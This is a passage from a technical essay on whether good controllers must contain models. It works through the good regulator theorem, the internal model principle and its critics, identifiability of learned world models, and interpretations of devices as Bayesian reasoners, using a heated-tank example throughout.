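Each test in the previous section can rule out only some mechanisms. Two results from control theory seem more conclusive, and psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have cited both as proofs that a controller must contain a model if it works well enough. The first, from 1970, concerns regulators of any kind, and the second, from 1976, concerns controllers that remove an error completely.

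### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that designers must model the system they regulate. They wrote that people at the time modelled air traffic or hormone balances hoping it would help, without knowing whether another method might be better. A proof would remove that doubt. It would also give brain scientists a reason to look for models in the brain, which regulates its owner's survival.

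The theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and the two together determine the outcome, Z. The regulator follows a rule p(R | S), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

as small as possible. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied.

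Suppose the tank starts at 10 or 20 degrees, equally often, and the regulator can choose a power of 2, 6 or 10 for one step. The water then reaches these temperatures:

| Temperature now | Power 2 | Power 6 | Power 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| 20 | 20 | 28 | 36 |

A regulator that chooses 6 at 10 degrees and 2 at 20 degrees always brings the water to 20, so the entropy is zero. If it chose 2 or 6 with equal probability whenever the water was at 10, the water would end up at 12 a quarter of the time and at 20 otherwise, and the entropy would be 0.81 bits.

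The proof generalises this. Suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes causes outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂. Moving a little probability to whichever of the two is more common overall would make the distribution less even, which always lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. In each state, then, every action an optimal regulator takes must lead to the same outcome. It may still choose at random between actions with the same effect, such as switching on either of two identical heaters, but always using the same heater leaves the outcome unchanged and makes the regulator simpler. Its action is then a function of the system's state, R = h(S), which is what Conant and Ashby mean when they call the regulator a model of the system.

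A table with two rows, one for each starting temperature, satisfies the theorem. The function h gives an action for each state but no next state, so it can't be run forward to predict what happens next. Conant and Ashby claim an isomorphism in their abstract, meaning a one-to-one match of structure, but their proof allows h to give the same action in many states. They accept that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, and describe these as unnecessarily complex. They also admit that "isomorphism" has so many definitions that someone could make almost any such claim true by choosing a suitable one.

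Low entropy also doesn't guarantee good control. A regulator that chooses 10 at 10 degrees and 6 at 20 degrees always brings the water to 28, and it too has an entropy of zero. The proof also lets the action depend directly on S, as if the regulator already knew the system's state, but for the tank with the late sensor, working out the present temperature was the hard part.

### Limited memory and changing goals

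John Wentworth proposed a fix to the good regulator theorem in 2021. In his version, the regulator first observes X, which is evidence about the system's state S, and keeps only a memory M of what it observed. It then receives Y, which determines the task, and chooses its action based on M and Y. Wentworth measures success by expected utility instead of entropy, so a regulator that reliably produces a bad outcome no longer counts as good.

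He makes three assumptions: the regulator is optimal, its memory holds as little information as possible, and the tasks are varied enough. "Varied enough" means that whenever two observations justify different beliefs about S, at least one task has a different best action under each belief. The result is that

M(X₁) = M(X₂) exactly when P(S | X₁) = P(S | X₂).

The memory stores only the probabilities that the observations justify. It has to distinguish two observations that justify different probabilities, because some task requires different actions after each. Distinguishing observations that justify the same probabilities would waste memory, because the same actions are best after either one in every task.

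Suppose the tank is at 10 or 20 degrees with equal probability, and a sensor correctly reports "cold" or "warm" four times out of five. The device takes three readings, so there are eight possible sequences. Each cold reading multiplies the odds that the water is cold by four and each warm reading divides them by four, so only the number of cold readings matters. The probability that the water is cold is 0.985 after three cold readings, 0.8 after two, 0.2 after one and 0.015 after none.

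The device then receives a measure of how bad each kind of mistake would be, and either heats the water or doesn't. If both mistakes are equally bad, it should heat whenever cold is more likely than warm, and one bit of memory is enough. If heating warm water is ten times worse than leaving cold water unheated, it should heat only if the probability of cold is above 10/11, so it has to distinguish three cold readings from two. If leaving cold water unheated is ten times worse than heating warm water, it has to distinguish one cold reading from none. A device that might face any of these tasks must store the number of cold readings.

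This improves on the original theorem because it concerns something stored inside the regulator. But the memory stores information about the present state, not a working model. A counter and a table with twelve entries, one for each combination of count and task, would be enough, without any prediction of how the water cools. The memory would have to reflect the tank's dynamics only if they were among the unknowns, for example if the tank might be insulated and the best action in some task depended on whether it was. Wentworth's conclusion also requires exact optimality and the smallest possible memory. A device with more memory could store all three readings in order and perform just as well.

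### The internal model principle

A controller that responds only to errors can act only after an error occurs. Conant and Ashby considered this inferior to sensing the cause directly. In their example, a cow's brain makes its body produce more heat when its blood cools. But if icy air blows past the cow, its skin senses the cold first, and the blood warms without cooling first. Controllers that respond only to errors can still eventually remove the error caused by a predictable disturbance, and the internal model principle describes what they need in order to do this.

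Take the tank with an up-to-date sensor and its lid off. If d is the disturbance, which is −1 in every step, the water follows

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 2 u(t) + d(t).

Let e be the error, 20 − x, and let the controller use the rule u = 2 + 0.5e. The water settles at 19.17 degrees. It can't settle at 20, because the tank now needs a power of 2.5 to stay there, and the rule gives only 2 when the error is zero. Raising the gain from 0.5 to k reduces the lasting error to 1/(0.2 + 2k). But above a gain of 0.9 the temperature swings more and more widely, so the lasting error can't get below half a degree.

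Now add a stored number, q, which the error changes:

u(t) = 2 + 0.5 e(t) + q(t)

q(t+1) = q(t) + 0.1 e(t).

If the lid comes off when the water is at 20 and q is zero, the water drops to 19 and then recovers to 19.2, 19.36 and so on, as the error shrinks by a fifth each step. Eventually the error disappears and q settles at 0.5, the extra power the tank needs. Engineers call this integral action, and in a PI controller it comes from the running total of past errors.

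Like the earlier PI formula, the rule for q keeps changing the command as long as there is an error, so the system can settle only where the error is zero. This argument doesn't depend on the tank's values of 0.8 and 2. If somebody also insulates the tank, the same controller still brings it to 20, with q at −0.5.

A constant disturbance obeys the rule d(t+1) = d(t). Once the error is zero, q obeys the same rule, q(t+1) = q(t). In the original tank, q is −d/2, so translating d into q meets the commuting condition. In this sense the controller contains a model of the disturbance, but it has no equation for the tank. The controller that restarted its prediction from each late reading had the tank's equation but no model of the disturbance, and it left the water at 17 degrees.

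A controller doesn't need a stored number if the designer knows the disturbance in advance. The rule u = 2.5 + 0.5e holds the tank at exactly 20 with the lid off, but the water settles at 20.83 if the lid goes back on. The principle therefore applies when one controller has to remove the error for a family of disturbances, or keep removing it when the plant changes.

### Following a wave

Suppose now that the lid is on and the disturbance follows a wave that repeats every six steps, with values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. With the rule without q, the water temperature swings by 0.90 degrees on either side of 20. Integral action increases the swing to 1.09 degrees, because q always lags behind the changing disturbance.

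This wave obeys d(t+1) = d(t) − d(t−1). Predicting it takes two numbers, the latest value and the one before. A controller that cancels it is

u(t) = 2 + 0.4 e(t) + q(t)

q(t+1) = q(t) − q(t−1) − 0.375 e(t).

If the water starts at 20 and q at zero, the error is 1 degree after the first step and then halves at every step. Once the error has gone, q follows the same rule as the wave, and the heater supplies exactly the heat that the disturbance removes. The 0.375 has a minus sign because a correction acts two steps after the disturbance that caused the error. By then, the wave has moved on by a third of a cycle and mostly reversed.

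For a wave with a period of P steps, the rule is d(t+1) = 2 cos(2π/P) d(t) − d(t−1), so the controller has to contain the right period. It doesn't need the wave's size or starting time, because the error corrects q for both. If the controller is built for a period of six steps and the real period is seven, a swing of about 0.4 degrees remains. The controller needs three stored numbers to cancel both an unknown constant and a wave.

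According to Bin and colleagues, the general design for linear plants combines a copy of the disturbance's dynamics, driven by the error, with a part that keeps the whole loop stable. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in 1976 that such a controller is necessary. They wrote that it must include "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals". The exogenous signals are the disturbances and any moving target, and "reduplicated" means that a plant with several regulated quantities needs a copy of the model for each.

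The wave example shows why. At zero error, the controller receives no varying signal, but the heater's power still has to rise and fall, so the variation must come from inside the controller. With a nonlinear plant, the signal the controller has to generate may differ from the disturbance. If the heat were proportional to the square of the heater's setting, for example, cancelling a pure wave would require a setting that wasn't a pure wave. According to Bin and colleagues, the controller then needs a model of the command that keeps the error at zero. They add that since the mid-1990s engineers have developed adaptive methods for disturbances whose dynamics aren't fully known.

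If a second sensor measured d before the controller acted, the controller could send 2 − d/2 and keep the water at 20 without the stored wave or any other memory. Conant and Ashby preferred this kind of regulation. But if the heater lost a tenth of its strength, a tenth of the wave would get through. A controller that responds to the error would still cancel the whole wave, as long as the loop remained stable.

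### What the abstract version assumes

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, divides the principle into two claims. The first is that perfect regulation by error feedback requires an internal model. The second is that a controller must have both error feedback and an internal model if its perfect regulation survives changes in the system's parameters. Wonham states both claims using only sets and functions, so that they might apply well beyond linear plants.

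Baltieri and colleagues restate this abstract version with four assumptions. The first divides the world into an environment that runs by itself, a plant that responds to the environment and the controller, and a controller that receives only the plant's state. The second is that regulation succeeds, meaning that wherever the whole system starts, it reaches a set of target states after a finite number of steps and then stays there. The tank's error approaches zero without reaching it, so the tank fits this assumption only if we treat a negligible error as zero.

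The third assumption is that once regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present state, not on measurements. The controller with q satisfies this, because a zero error leaves q unchanged. But Baltieri and colleagues point out that many control strategies don't. If there is noise and the target is a range instead of a single value, the controller must keep reacting to measurements to keep the system within the range. For example, the thermostat with an up-to-date sensor keeps the water between about 15 and 24 degrees, which could be the target range, but its switch keeps responding to the thermometer.

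Baltieri and colleagues prove from these three assumptions that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. The proof is short because the assumptions already contain most of the result. The translation takes the state of the whole system and keeps the controller's part. Under the third assumption, that part has its own transition function, so the commuting condition holds.

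To show that the controller models the environment alone, they need a fourth assumption, which is that when regulation is perfect, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. They find this assumption hard to motivate, although the conclusion that people usually associate with the principle depends on it. It holds for the tank with q, where a disturbance of −1 goes only with a temperature of 20 and a q of 0.5.

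Suppose the tank has two identical heaters, each with its own stored number, and the same error changes both numbers by the same amount. The water still reaches 20, but the disturbance determines only the sum of the two numbers. Their difference keeps its starting value, so with the lid off they might settle at 0.5 and 0, or at 0.25 each. Regulation is as good as before, but the same state of the environment can now occur with many different states of the whole system.

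The four assumptions still allow a controller with only one state, which does not model its environment in any useful sense. Wonham excludes this case by requiring detectability, which means that the environment's initial state can be worked out from the controller's whole sequence of states. Suppose that two environment states went with the same controller state during perfect regulation. The controller's later states depend only on its present state, so they would be the same in both cases, and the sequence could not distinguish the two. That would contradict detectability, so each environment state must have its own controller state. The theorem adds only a little to its assumptions by showing that if the controller's states reveal the environment's state over time, they also reveal it at each moment.

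### Putters, springs and usable predictions

Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that both results define "model" so loosely that things without any internal model qualify. Thobani's example against the good regulator theorem is a golf green that slopes so that every ball rolls into the hole. The putter can point anywhere between 60 and 120 degrees, and the simplest regulator keeps it at a fixed angle, such as 63 degrees. This regulator is optimal because the outcome never varies. The putter's angle is also a constant function of the hole's location, so the putter counts as a model of that location under Conant and Ashby's definition.

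Thobani also questions whether the regulator without randomness is the simplest. Removing the last bit of noise from a device can take extra work.

Detectability rules out the putter as a counterexample to the internal model principle, so Thobani instead uses a bicycle with a suspension spring, ridden over bumpy ground. The ground is the environment, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. Regulation counts as perfect when the ground is level. Thobani stipulates that each change in height is half the previous one until the ground levels out, and that each height gives the spring a different length. The spring's states then match the ground's states one to one and follow their own transition function, so the spring meets Wonham's assumptions and counts as an internal model of the ground.

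A real bicycle spring wouldn't meet the second stipulation, because on level ground it carries the same weight at any height and so would be the same length at the top of a hill as at the bottom. A spring mounted between the wheel and a beam at a fixed height would have the required lengths, but it would be no more of a model than the real spring, because it changes length only when the ground pushes on it. If somebody lifted the wheel, nobody could use the spring to find out whether the ground rises or falls next.

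The spring qualifies because the formal condition requires only that its next state can be calculated from its present one, even if something outside the spring causes the change. Ruling out outside causes would exclude the spring, but Thobani has another counterexample, a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave throws the rock up the beach if it is high, or drags it to the seabed if it is low, and the rock stays there. Suppose the rock also contains a natural clock, such as steady radioactive decay. Somebody could then calculate the height of every later wave from the rock's position and clock, and so group the rock's states to match the waves, although the waves no longer affect it.

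Thobani replies that these groups are infinitely long lists, which nobody could use without already knowing the waves. That is true of irregular waves, and the counter matched to a single run of the tank has the same problem. But if the waves alternate, anyone who could read the clock could predict them from whether its count is odd or even. Thobani's other objection, that the rock doesn't use the match for anything, is better in this case.

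Thobani therefore proposes a stricter requirement. An agent or controller must be able to use the model's variables as predictions about the target, and these predictions must help explain its success. The model's ability to run without outside input may also matter, though Thobani doesn't insist on complete independence.

The controller for the six-step wave passes this test. If an engineer disconnects the sensor after the error has gone, so that the controller receives a constant error of zero, the two stored numbers keep generating the wave. The water stays at 20 as long as the disturbance keeps the same pattern. Changing the stored numbers moves the water away from 20, so the controller's success depends on them. Integral action also passes, but barely, because it predicts only that the disturbance will stay the same. Thobani's objection is therefore strong against the abstract definition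 of a model, but much weaker against the controllers covered by Francis and Wonham's theorem.

### Thermostats and governors

Richard Kennaway argued in 2009 that control as such doesn't require a model, and that an ordinary room thermostat contains none. In his view, a controller has a model if it contains signals that are designed to relate to each other as the corresponding things outside do. A thermostat has no such signals. It doesn't measure the sunshine coming through the window or predict the temperature, and it behaves no differently when it is failing. He accepts that the designer has a model, and that some controllers, such as the Smith predictor, do too.

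He also describes a simulated six-legged robot that walks over hills to find food. It contains 44 simple controllers, each with an output proportional to an error. It has no information about the ground ahead, and its only model is of its own body. People who watch it go round a hill tend to think, mistakenly, that it planned the route.

One reply was that the thermostat's sensor is a model of the temperature. Kennaway was willing to call it a trivial model with a single variable. But a thermometer has the same model and doesn't control anything. The thermostat works because of its rule for switching the heater on and off, and that rule doesn't represent anything outside the thermostat. Others defined a model as mutual information with the surroundings, but that definition is too easy to meet, for the reasons given earlier.

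Another reply was that the thermostat works only because its designer reasoned well, so it uses that reasoning indirectly. Kennaway answered that how a device came to exist and how it operates are different questions. An engineer can explain everything the thermostat does from its parts, without knowing what its designer was thinking. The distinction is clearer in evolved control systems, because they had no designer.

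The most technical reply was that a simple controller can contain an implicit model. For certain linear problems with random noise, a simple linear controller gives exactly the same commands as one that calculates probabilities from an explicit model. No controller can do better on average, so in a sense the simple one already does all the useful calculation. One difficulty, also raised in the reply, is that a single controller can be the best one for several different problems.

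An engineer can work back from the rule u = 2 + 0.4(20 − x) to the tank's 0.8 and 2 only by knowing that the designer wanted to reach 20 in one step. If the designer had wanted to halve the error in each step, the same rule would be right for a tank that keeps 0.9 of its warmth and whose heater adds one degree per unit of power. The rule therefore implies a particular model only when combined with an assumed goal, and an engineer who looked only at the device couldn't tell which tank it was for.

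Philosophers have had a similar dispute about the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. The engine turns a vertical spindle that has two weighted arms hinged to it. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor works without representations, and that the mind might work similarly. The angle of the arms varies with the engine's speed, but he thought correlation alone explains nothing, since many things correlate. In his view, something is a representation only if it stands in for a state of affairs and so enables the system to respond appropriately. The angle and the speed continuously affect each other, and he thought this relationship was subtler than representation. A few equations describe how they change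 together without treating either as a sign of the other.

William Bechtel answered in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed. The engine's speed affects the valve only through the angle, so an explanation of why the valve opens and closes at the right times has to mention that the angle stands in for the speed. This looks like a good answer on van Gelder's own definition. Some later commentators think that Bechtel and van Gelder were using different ideas of representation, and that cognitive science has no agreed test for deciding between those ideas.

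The governor could contain a representation, as Bechtel thought, without containing a working model. The angle of its arms is a single quantity, like the height of the liquid in a thermometer. With the spindle disconnected from the engine, the arms would drop, and nobody could use them to predict how the engine would respond to more steam.

The internal model principle doesn't require the governor to have a model either, because the governor's regulation isn't perfect. Each valve position goes with one arm angle, and each steady angle goes with one speed. With a heavier load, the engine needs more steam, so it settles at a slightly lower speed, just as the water settled at 19.17 degrees with the lid off. To hold exactly the same speed under every load, the engine would need another part that kept adjusting the valve until the error was gone, as q does for the tank.

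## When can internal states be read in terms of the problem being solved?

A controller can contain an accurate model of its plant even if no number in the model corresponds to a part of the plant. Take two separate tanks with their heaters off. The first keeps 0.8 of its warmth in each step, and the second, which has poor insulation, keeps 0.5. If p and q are their temperatures, then

p(t+1) = 0.8 p(t)

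q(t+1) = 0.5 q(t).

A device could equally well store the sum of the temperatures, s = p + q, and their difference, d = p − q. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

s(t+1) = 0.65 s(t) + 0.15 d(t)

d(t+1) = 0.15 s(t) + 0.65 d(t).

With the tanks at 20 and 10 degrees, the device holds their sum and difference, 30 and 10. It moves to 21 and 11, which is correct because the tanks go to 16 and 5. But the matrix of coefficients is now [[0.65, 0.15], [0.15, 0.65]], and none of its entries is the coefficient for either tank. An engineer who found this matrix in a device could easily misread the 0.15 as heat passing between the two tanks, though none does. The poorly mixed tank from earlier has a matrix of the same form, with 0.7 and 0.1, and there the 0.1 does stand for heat passing between the tank's two halves.

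### What the data can fix

Any linear model allows such a change of coordinates. Let x be the list of state variables, u the commands and y the measurements, and let T be any matrix that has an inverse. If z = Tx, the two models

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), y(t) = C x(t)

z(t+1) = TAT⁻¹ z(t) + TB u(t), y(t) = CT⁻¹ z(t)

give the same measurements for every sequence of commands. However long an engineer records the commands and measurements, the record can't favour one model over the other. Engineers call the change from x to z a similarity transformation. *Identification of parameterized gray-box state-space systems* (2014) describes finding some matrices that fit the data as an easy problem by now, but the data fix them only up to such a transformation, and the physical parameters may be hard to extract from the result.

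Some properties of the model, such as the matrix's eigenvalues, are the same in all coordinates. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.8 and 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5, which are the two tanks' coefficients. An engineer who knows that the tanks are separate can look for combinations of s and d that each follow their own equation. These are s + d, which is 2p, and s − d, which is 2q. In the poorly mixed tank, the same search would find the average temperature and the difference between the halves, because the two halves affect each other. The search recovers the parts only if the engineer is right about how they are connected.

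This is the idea behind grey-box identification, in which the engineer knows the form of the equations but not all their coefficients. The 2014 paper's method starts with matrices fitted in arbitrary coordinates and searches for the transformation that puts them into the known physical form. The paper proves that the solution is unique if the fitted model is correct and the data can in principle determine the physical parameters.

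That second condition can fail. According to *Identification of Structured LTI MIMO State-Space Models* (2015), the data can't determine more parameters than the number of state variables multiplied by the combined number of commands and measurements. Suppose one heater warms both tanks and one sensor reads a blend of their temperatures. The limit is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, but there are six unknowns: two coefficients, two heater strengths and two weights in the blend. Doubling the heater's strength in the first tank and halving that tank's weight in the blend would leave every reading unchanged. If the engineer measures the weights separately, four unknowns remain, and the data can determine them except for which tank is which. Having fewer unknowns than the limit isn't always enough, because if only the first tank's heater strength and weight were unknown, the data would still give only their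 product.

Knowing how a system is built can also make a nonlinear model of it smaller. *Grey-box state-space identification of nonlinear mechanical vibrations* (2018) assumes that a structure's nonlinear behaviour comes from particular places, so each nonlinear term in the model is a polynomial in one variable, with a few coefficients that have a physical meaning. A black-box model needs polynomials in several variables, with many more coefficients.

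### Coordinates that a network has learned

Training can leave a neural network's latent state in almost any coordinates, including nonlinear ones. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study how much the LeJEPA training method narrows the range of possible coordinates. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give successive observations similar latent states. It also pushes the distribution of latent states towards a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, which stops the encoder from giving every observation the same latent state.

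The theorem concerns a world with independent Gaussian variables, each of which follows

z(t+1) = ρ z(t) + √(1 − ρ²) η(t),

where η is random noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. The network sees only some unknown function of these variables. If the training succeeds completely, the latent state is the list of true variables, rotated or reflected but not otherwise distorted. The reason is that a linear function of the variables has a correlation of ρ with its own next value, while a purely quadratic one has ρ² and a purely cubic one ρ³. With ρ at 0.8, these are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes successive latent states less alike. Small failures in training do limited harm. With the same ρ and the right overall spread, missing the best possible score by 0.032 allows an average squared error of at most 0.11, where each true variable has a variance of 1.

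Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, statistics that stay the same over time and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution with this guarantee. The result therefore depends on the world as well as the network.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) recovers both the state and its response to a controller's actions, again up to a rotation or reflection, provided that the actions vary even when the state is the same. The tank that stayed at 20 degrees did not meet this condition because its heater stayed at 1, so two different pairs of coefficients fitted its record.

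The remaining rotation is harder to remove than the mixing in the two-tank example. Those tanks lost warmth at different rates, so the mixing could be detected from the matrix. In the Gaussian world, every variable has the same ρ. If both tanks kept 0.8 of their warmth, their sum and difference would each follow the same equation as the tanks themselves, and the matrix would not show that they were mixtures.

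The rotation doesn't always matter. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the rotated coordinates gives the same plan at the same cost if rotating the state doesn't change the costs. This condition holds for a cost that depends only on the state's distance from its average, but not for a rule that the second tank must stay below 30 degrees. To apply that rule, a controller would need to know which combination of its latent variables is the second tank's temperature. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a knife. If one latent variable mixes both positions, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife.

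### Telling the variables apart

No test based only on the distribution of the latent states can find the right rotation, because rotating a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction leaves it unchanged. Zheng and colleagues instead use how the observations depend on the variables. They define a variable's dependency footprint as the set of observed quantities it affects. If no two variables have the same footprint, and one further condition holds, the true variables are the ones with the fewest dependencies in total.

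With a separate gauge on each tank, each temperature affects one gauge, which makes two dependencies. The sum and the difference each affect both gauges, which makes four, so the method picks the temperatures. If both temperatures affected a single gauge, their footprints would be the same and the method couldn't separate them.

The further condition is that the effects of different variables on a gauge must not cancel out in some fixed combination. Suppose that three gauges show p + q, p − q and p, where p and q are tank temperatures. The two temperatures affect different sets of gauges, with five dependencies in all. But their sum affects only the first and third gauges, and their difference only the second and third. That makes four dependencies, so the method would wrongly select the sum and difference instead of the temperatures. To rule this out, any gauge that responds to more than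 one variable has to respond nonlinearly. Even when the method works, it doesn't determine the order or sign of the variables, so somebody still has to find out which one is the first tank's temperature and whether a higher value means hotter or colder.

Variety in the environment can also help. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) deals with systems whose dynamics depend on hidden properties of the environment, as a tank's cooling depends on its insulation. If the environments vary enough, a network's estimates of these properties match the true ones, except possibly for their order, scale and zero point. With labelled examples, engineers can also train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from the latent state. A linear probe is enough to undo a rotation.

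The most direct solution is to name the variables before training. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, do this for two small grid games. In one, an agent must step on a button to open a door, then reach a goal while avoiding lava. Each latent variable is the degree to which a statement such as "the agent is in row 1, column 2" is true. The designers write the transition rules in a formal logic, and training adjusts only the encoder, which turns an image into values for these statements. Training needs few labels, which indicate whether certain events happened in each game as a whole, such as the agent reaching the goal, but not where anything was.

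An encoder can satisfy the known rules without using the names as intended. For example, one rule states that if the agent moves right and stays in the same square, there must be a wall to its right. An encoder can satisfy this rule by never detecting an agent. Andreoni and colleagues therefore block the training signal that would change the "if" part of such rules, so training can adjust only the conclusion about the wall. The finished model recognised the named objects much more accurately than a purely neural one. Because the rules are separate from the encoder, the designers can also replace them without retraining it, for example to plan for a door that opens and closes at every step. But the method assumes complete and correct rules, no randomness and a full view of the board. It is grey-box identification with a neural network in place of the unknown sensor equation, so it needs somebody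 who already knows how the plant works.

### Reading a state as a belief

So far, we have read devices by matching their numbers with quantities in the plant. The Kalman filter suggests another way to read them, because one of its two numbers, the variance, describes the estimate rather than the water. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives conditions under which an observer can treat a device's states as beliefs.

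An interpretation has two parts. The interpretation map, ψ, assigns to each internal state a probability for each hypothesis h about the outside world. The second part is a model of how the world produces the device's inputs, φ(s | h), which is the probability of input s if h is true. Suppose for now that the hidden fact stays the same. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever input s takes the device from state y to state y′,

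ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) / Σ ψ(k | y) φ(s | k),

where the sum is over all hypotheses k. The right-hand side is Bayes' rule. This is another commuting condition, except that the translation now runs from the device to possible states of the world instead of from the world to the model.

One of their examples is a counter, which can be put in terms of the tank. A sensor repeatedly reports "cold" or "warm", and the counter goes up by one for each "cold" and down by one for each "warm". Take the model that the tank is either cold or warm throughout and that the sensor is right three times out of four. If k is the count, the belief that the tank is cold is 3ᵏ/(1 + 3ᵏ). At a count of 1 this is 0.75. If the next report is "cold", Bayes' rule gives

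0.75 × 0.75 / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9,

which is the value assigned to a count of 2. If the next report is "warm", it gives 0.5, the value assigned to 0.

Another observer might take the sensor to be right four times out of five. That gives a second consistent interpretation of the same counter:

| Count | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in "cold", sensor right 3 times in 4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
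| Belief in "cold", sensor right 4 times in 5 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

Both rows fit the counter equally well. But an observer can't assign just any beliefs. Values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for counts of 0, 1 and 2 would mean that the first "cold" multiplied the odds by 1.5 and the second by 6, whereas a sensor with fixed reliability would multiply them by the same factor each time.

Virgo and colleagues also describe a machine that keeps both counts separately. An observer can read it as estimating the proportion of reports that are "cold", starting with no preference for any proportion. The observer can also use only the difference between the counts and read the machine as the counter above. After 102 reports of "cold" and 100 of "warm", the first reading gives a probability of about 0.505 that the next report is "cold". On the second reading, the difference is 2, so the belief in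 "cold" is 0.9 and the probability that the next report is "cold" is 0.7. Both readings follow Bayes' rule, but a person who saw these reports would surely abandon the second reading's assumption that the sensor is right three times out of four.

This is possible because consistency depends only on the device, and the model in an interpretation can be wrong about the world. Virgo and colleagues intend this because they want a definition under which a device that reasons correctly in one place is still reasoning in another, where it may draw false conclusions.

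The definition applies to the Kalman filter with almost no change. The filter's internal state consists of two numbers, x̂ and P, which the interpretation map turns into a normal distribution with mean x̂ and variance P. The hidden fact is now a changing temperature, so the model must include the tank's equation and the sizes of the errors. With the heater off and the earlier values of Q and R, a filter at 10 degrees with a variance of 4 predicts 8 degrees. If the sensor then reads 10, the filter moves to 9.6 degrees with a variance of 0.8, exactly the mean and variance that Bayes' rule gives.

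If the filter has a fixed gain and stores only x̂, some of this is lost. A gain of 0.65 is right when Q is 1.44 and R is 1, which gives a typical error of 0.8 degrees. It is also right when both variances are ten times larger, which gives a typical error of about 2.5 degrees. The device works the same way in both cases, so an engineer who examined it couldn't tell how large an error its designer expected.

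For a random device with separate, countable states, whether an interpretation is consistent depends on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If every input could take the device from any state to any other, every state would have to carry the same belief, because any of them could follow the same evidence. So even a tiny chance of a memory fault that could change the count to any other value would leave the counter with only trivial interpretations. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate reasoning, which real devices would need.

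### Adding goals

A belief alone doesn't explain why a controller sends one command rather than another. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals using a standard type of problem, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP consists of sets of hidden states, actions and sensor values, the probability P(h′, s | h, a) that action a in state h leads to state h′ and sensor value s, and a reward r(h, a). The aim is to choose actions that maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

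Since the state is hidden, the best action depends on a belief b, which gives each hidden state a probability. The value of a belief satisfies

V(b) = max [ Σ b(h) r(h, a) + γ Σ P(s | b, a) V(b′) ].

The maximum is over actions. The first sum is the expected immediate reward, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action a and sensor value s. An observer can read a device as solving such a problem if the beliefs assigned to its states update consistently, taking into account how its actions affect the hidden state, and if its output in every state is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

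Biehl and Virgo show that such devices exist by building one from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978, which has two hidden states, two actions and two sensor values. The device's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability of the first hidden state. From 0.5, it moves to 0.648 after one sensor value and to 0.12 after the other, as Bayes' rule requires. The device's output changes from one action to the other at 0.1188.

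An observer can still interpret the counter in more than one way. Suppose it controls a lamp that lights when the count is 2 or more. The lamp has no effect on the tank or the sensor, so the best action is always the one with the higher expected immediate reward. If lighting the lamp earns 1 point when the tank is cold and loses 4 when it is warm, and leaving it dark earns nothing, it is best to light it when the belief in "cold" is above 0.8. With a sensor that is right three times out of four, the belief first passes 0.8 at a count of 2, so the device solves the problem. If the sensor is right four times out of five and a false alarm loses 10 points, the threshold rises to about 0.91, which the belief also first passes at a count of 2. An observer can therefore interpret the device as solving either problem, with a less reliable sensor and a smaller penalty for false alarms or with a more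 reliable sensor and a larger penalty.

The device never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation. The definition also allows trivial problems. If every action earns the same reward in every state, then every action is optimal and any device solves the problem. Such an interpretation is informative only if few devices would solve the problem.

### A belief reading for every good regulator

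Conant and Ashby's theorem showed that a regulator's action is a function of the system's state, which is much weaker than showing that the regulator has beliefs about the system. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. They use sets of possibilities instead of probabilities, and they assume that the device and its environment are deterministic. The device may see only part of the environment.

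The observer chooses a good set, which contains the acceptable combinations of device state and environment state. The device is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of combinations that the device and environment never leave once they are in it. The belief assigned to a device state is the set of environment states that occur with it in this collection.

The thermostat with the up-to-date sensor sets the heater to 4 when the water is below 18 degrees and switches it off when the water is above 22. The water can get as cold as 14.4 degrees, if it starts a step at 18 with the heater off, and as hot as 25.6, if it starts a step at 22 with the heater on. If the switch is on and the water is between 14.4 and 22, or the switch is off and the water is between 18 and 25.6, then one of these two conditions will hold at every later step. So if the good set allows any temperature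 from 14 to 26, the thermostat is a good regulator. An observer can read "on" as the belief that the water is between 14.4 and 22 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 18 and 25.6.

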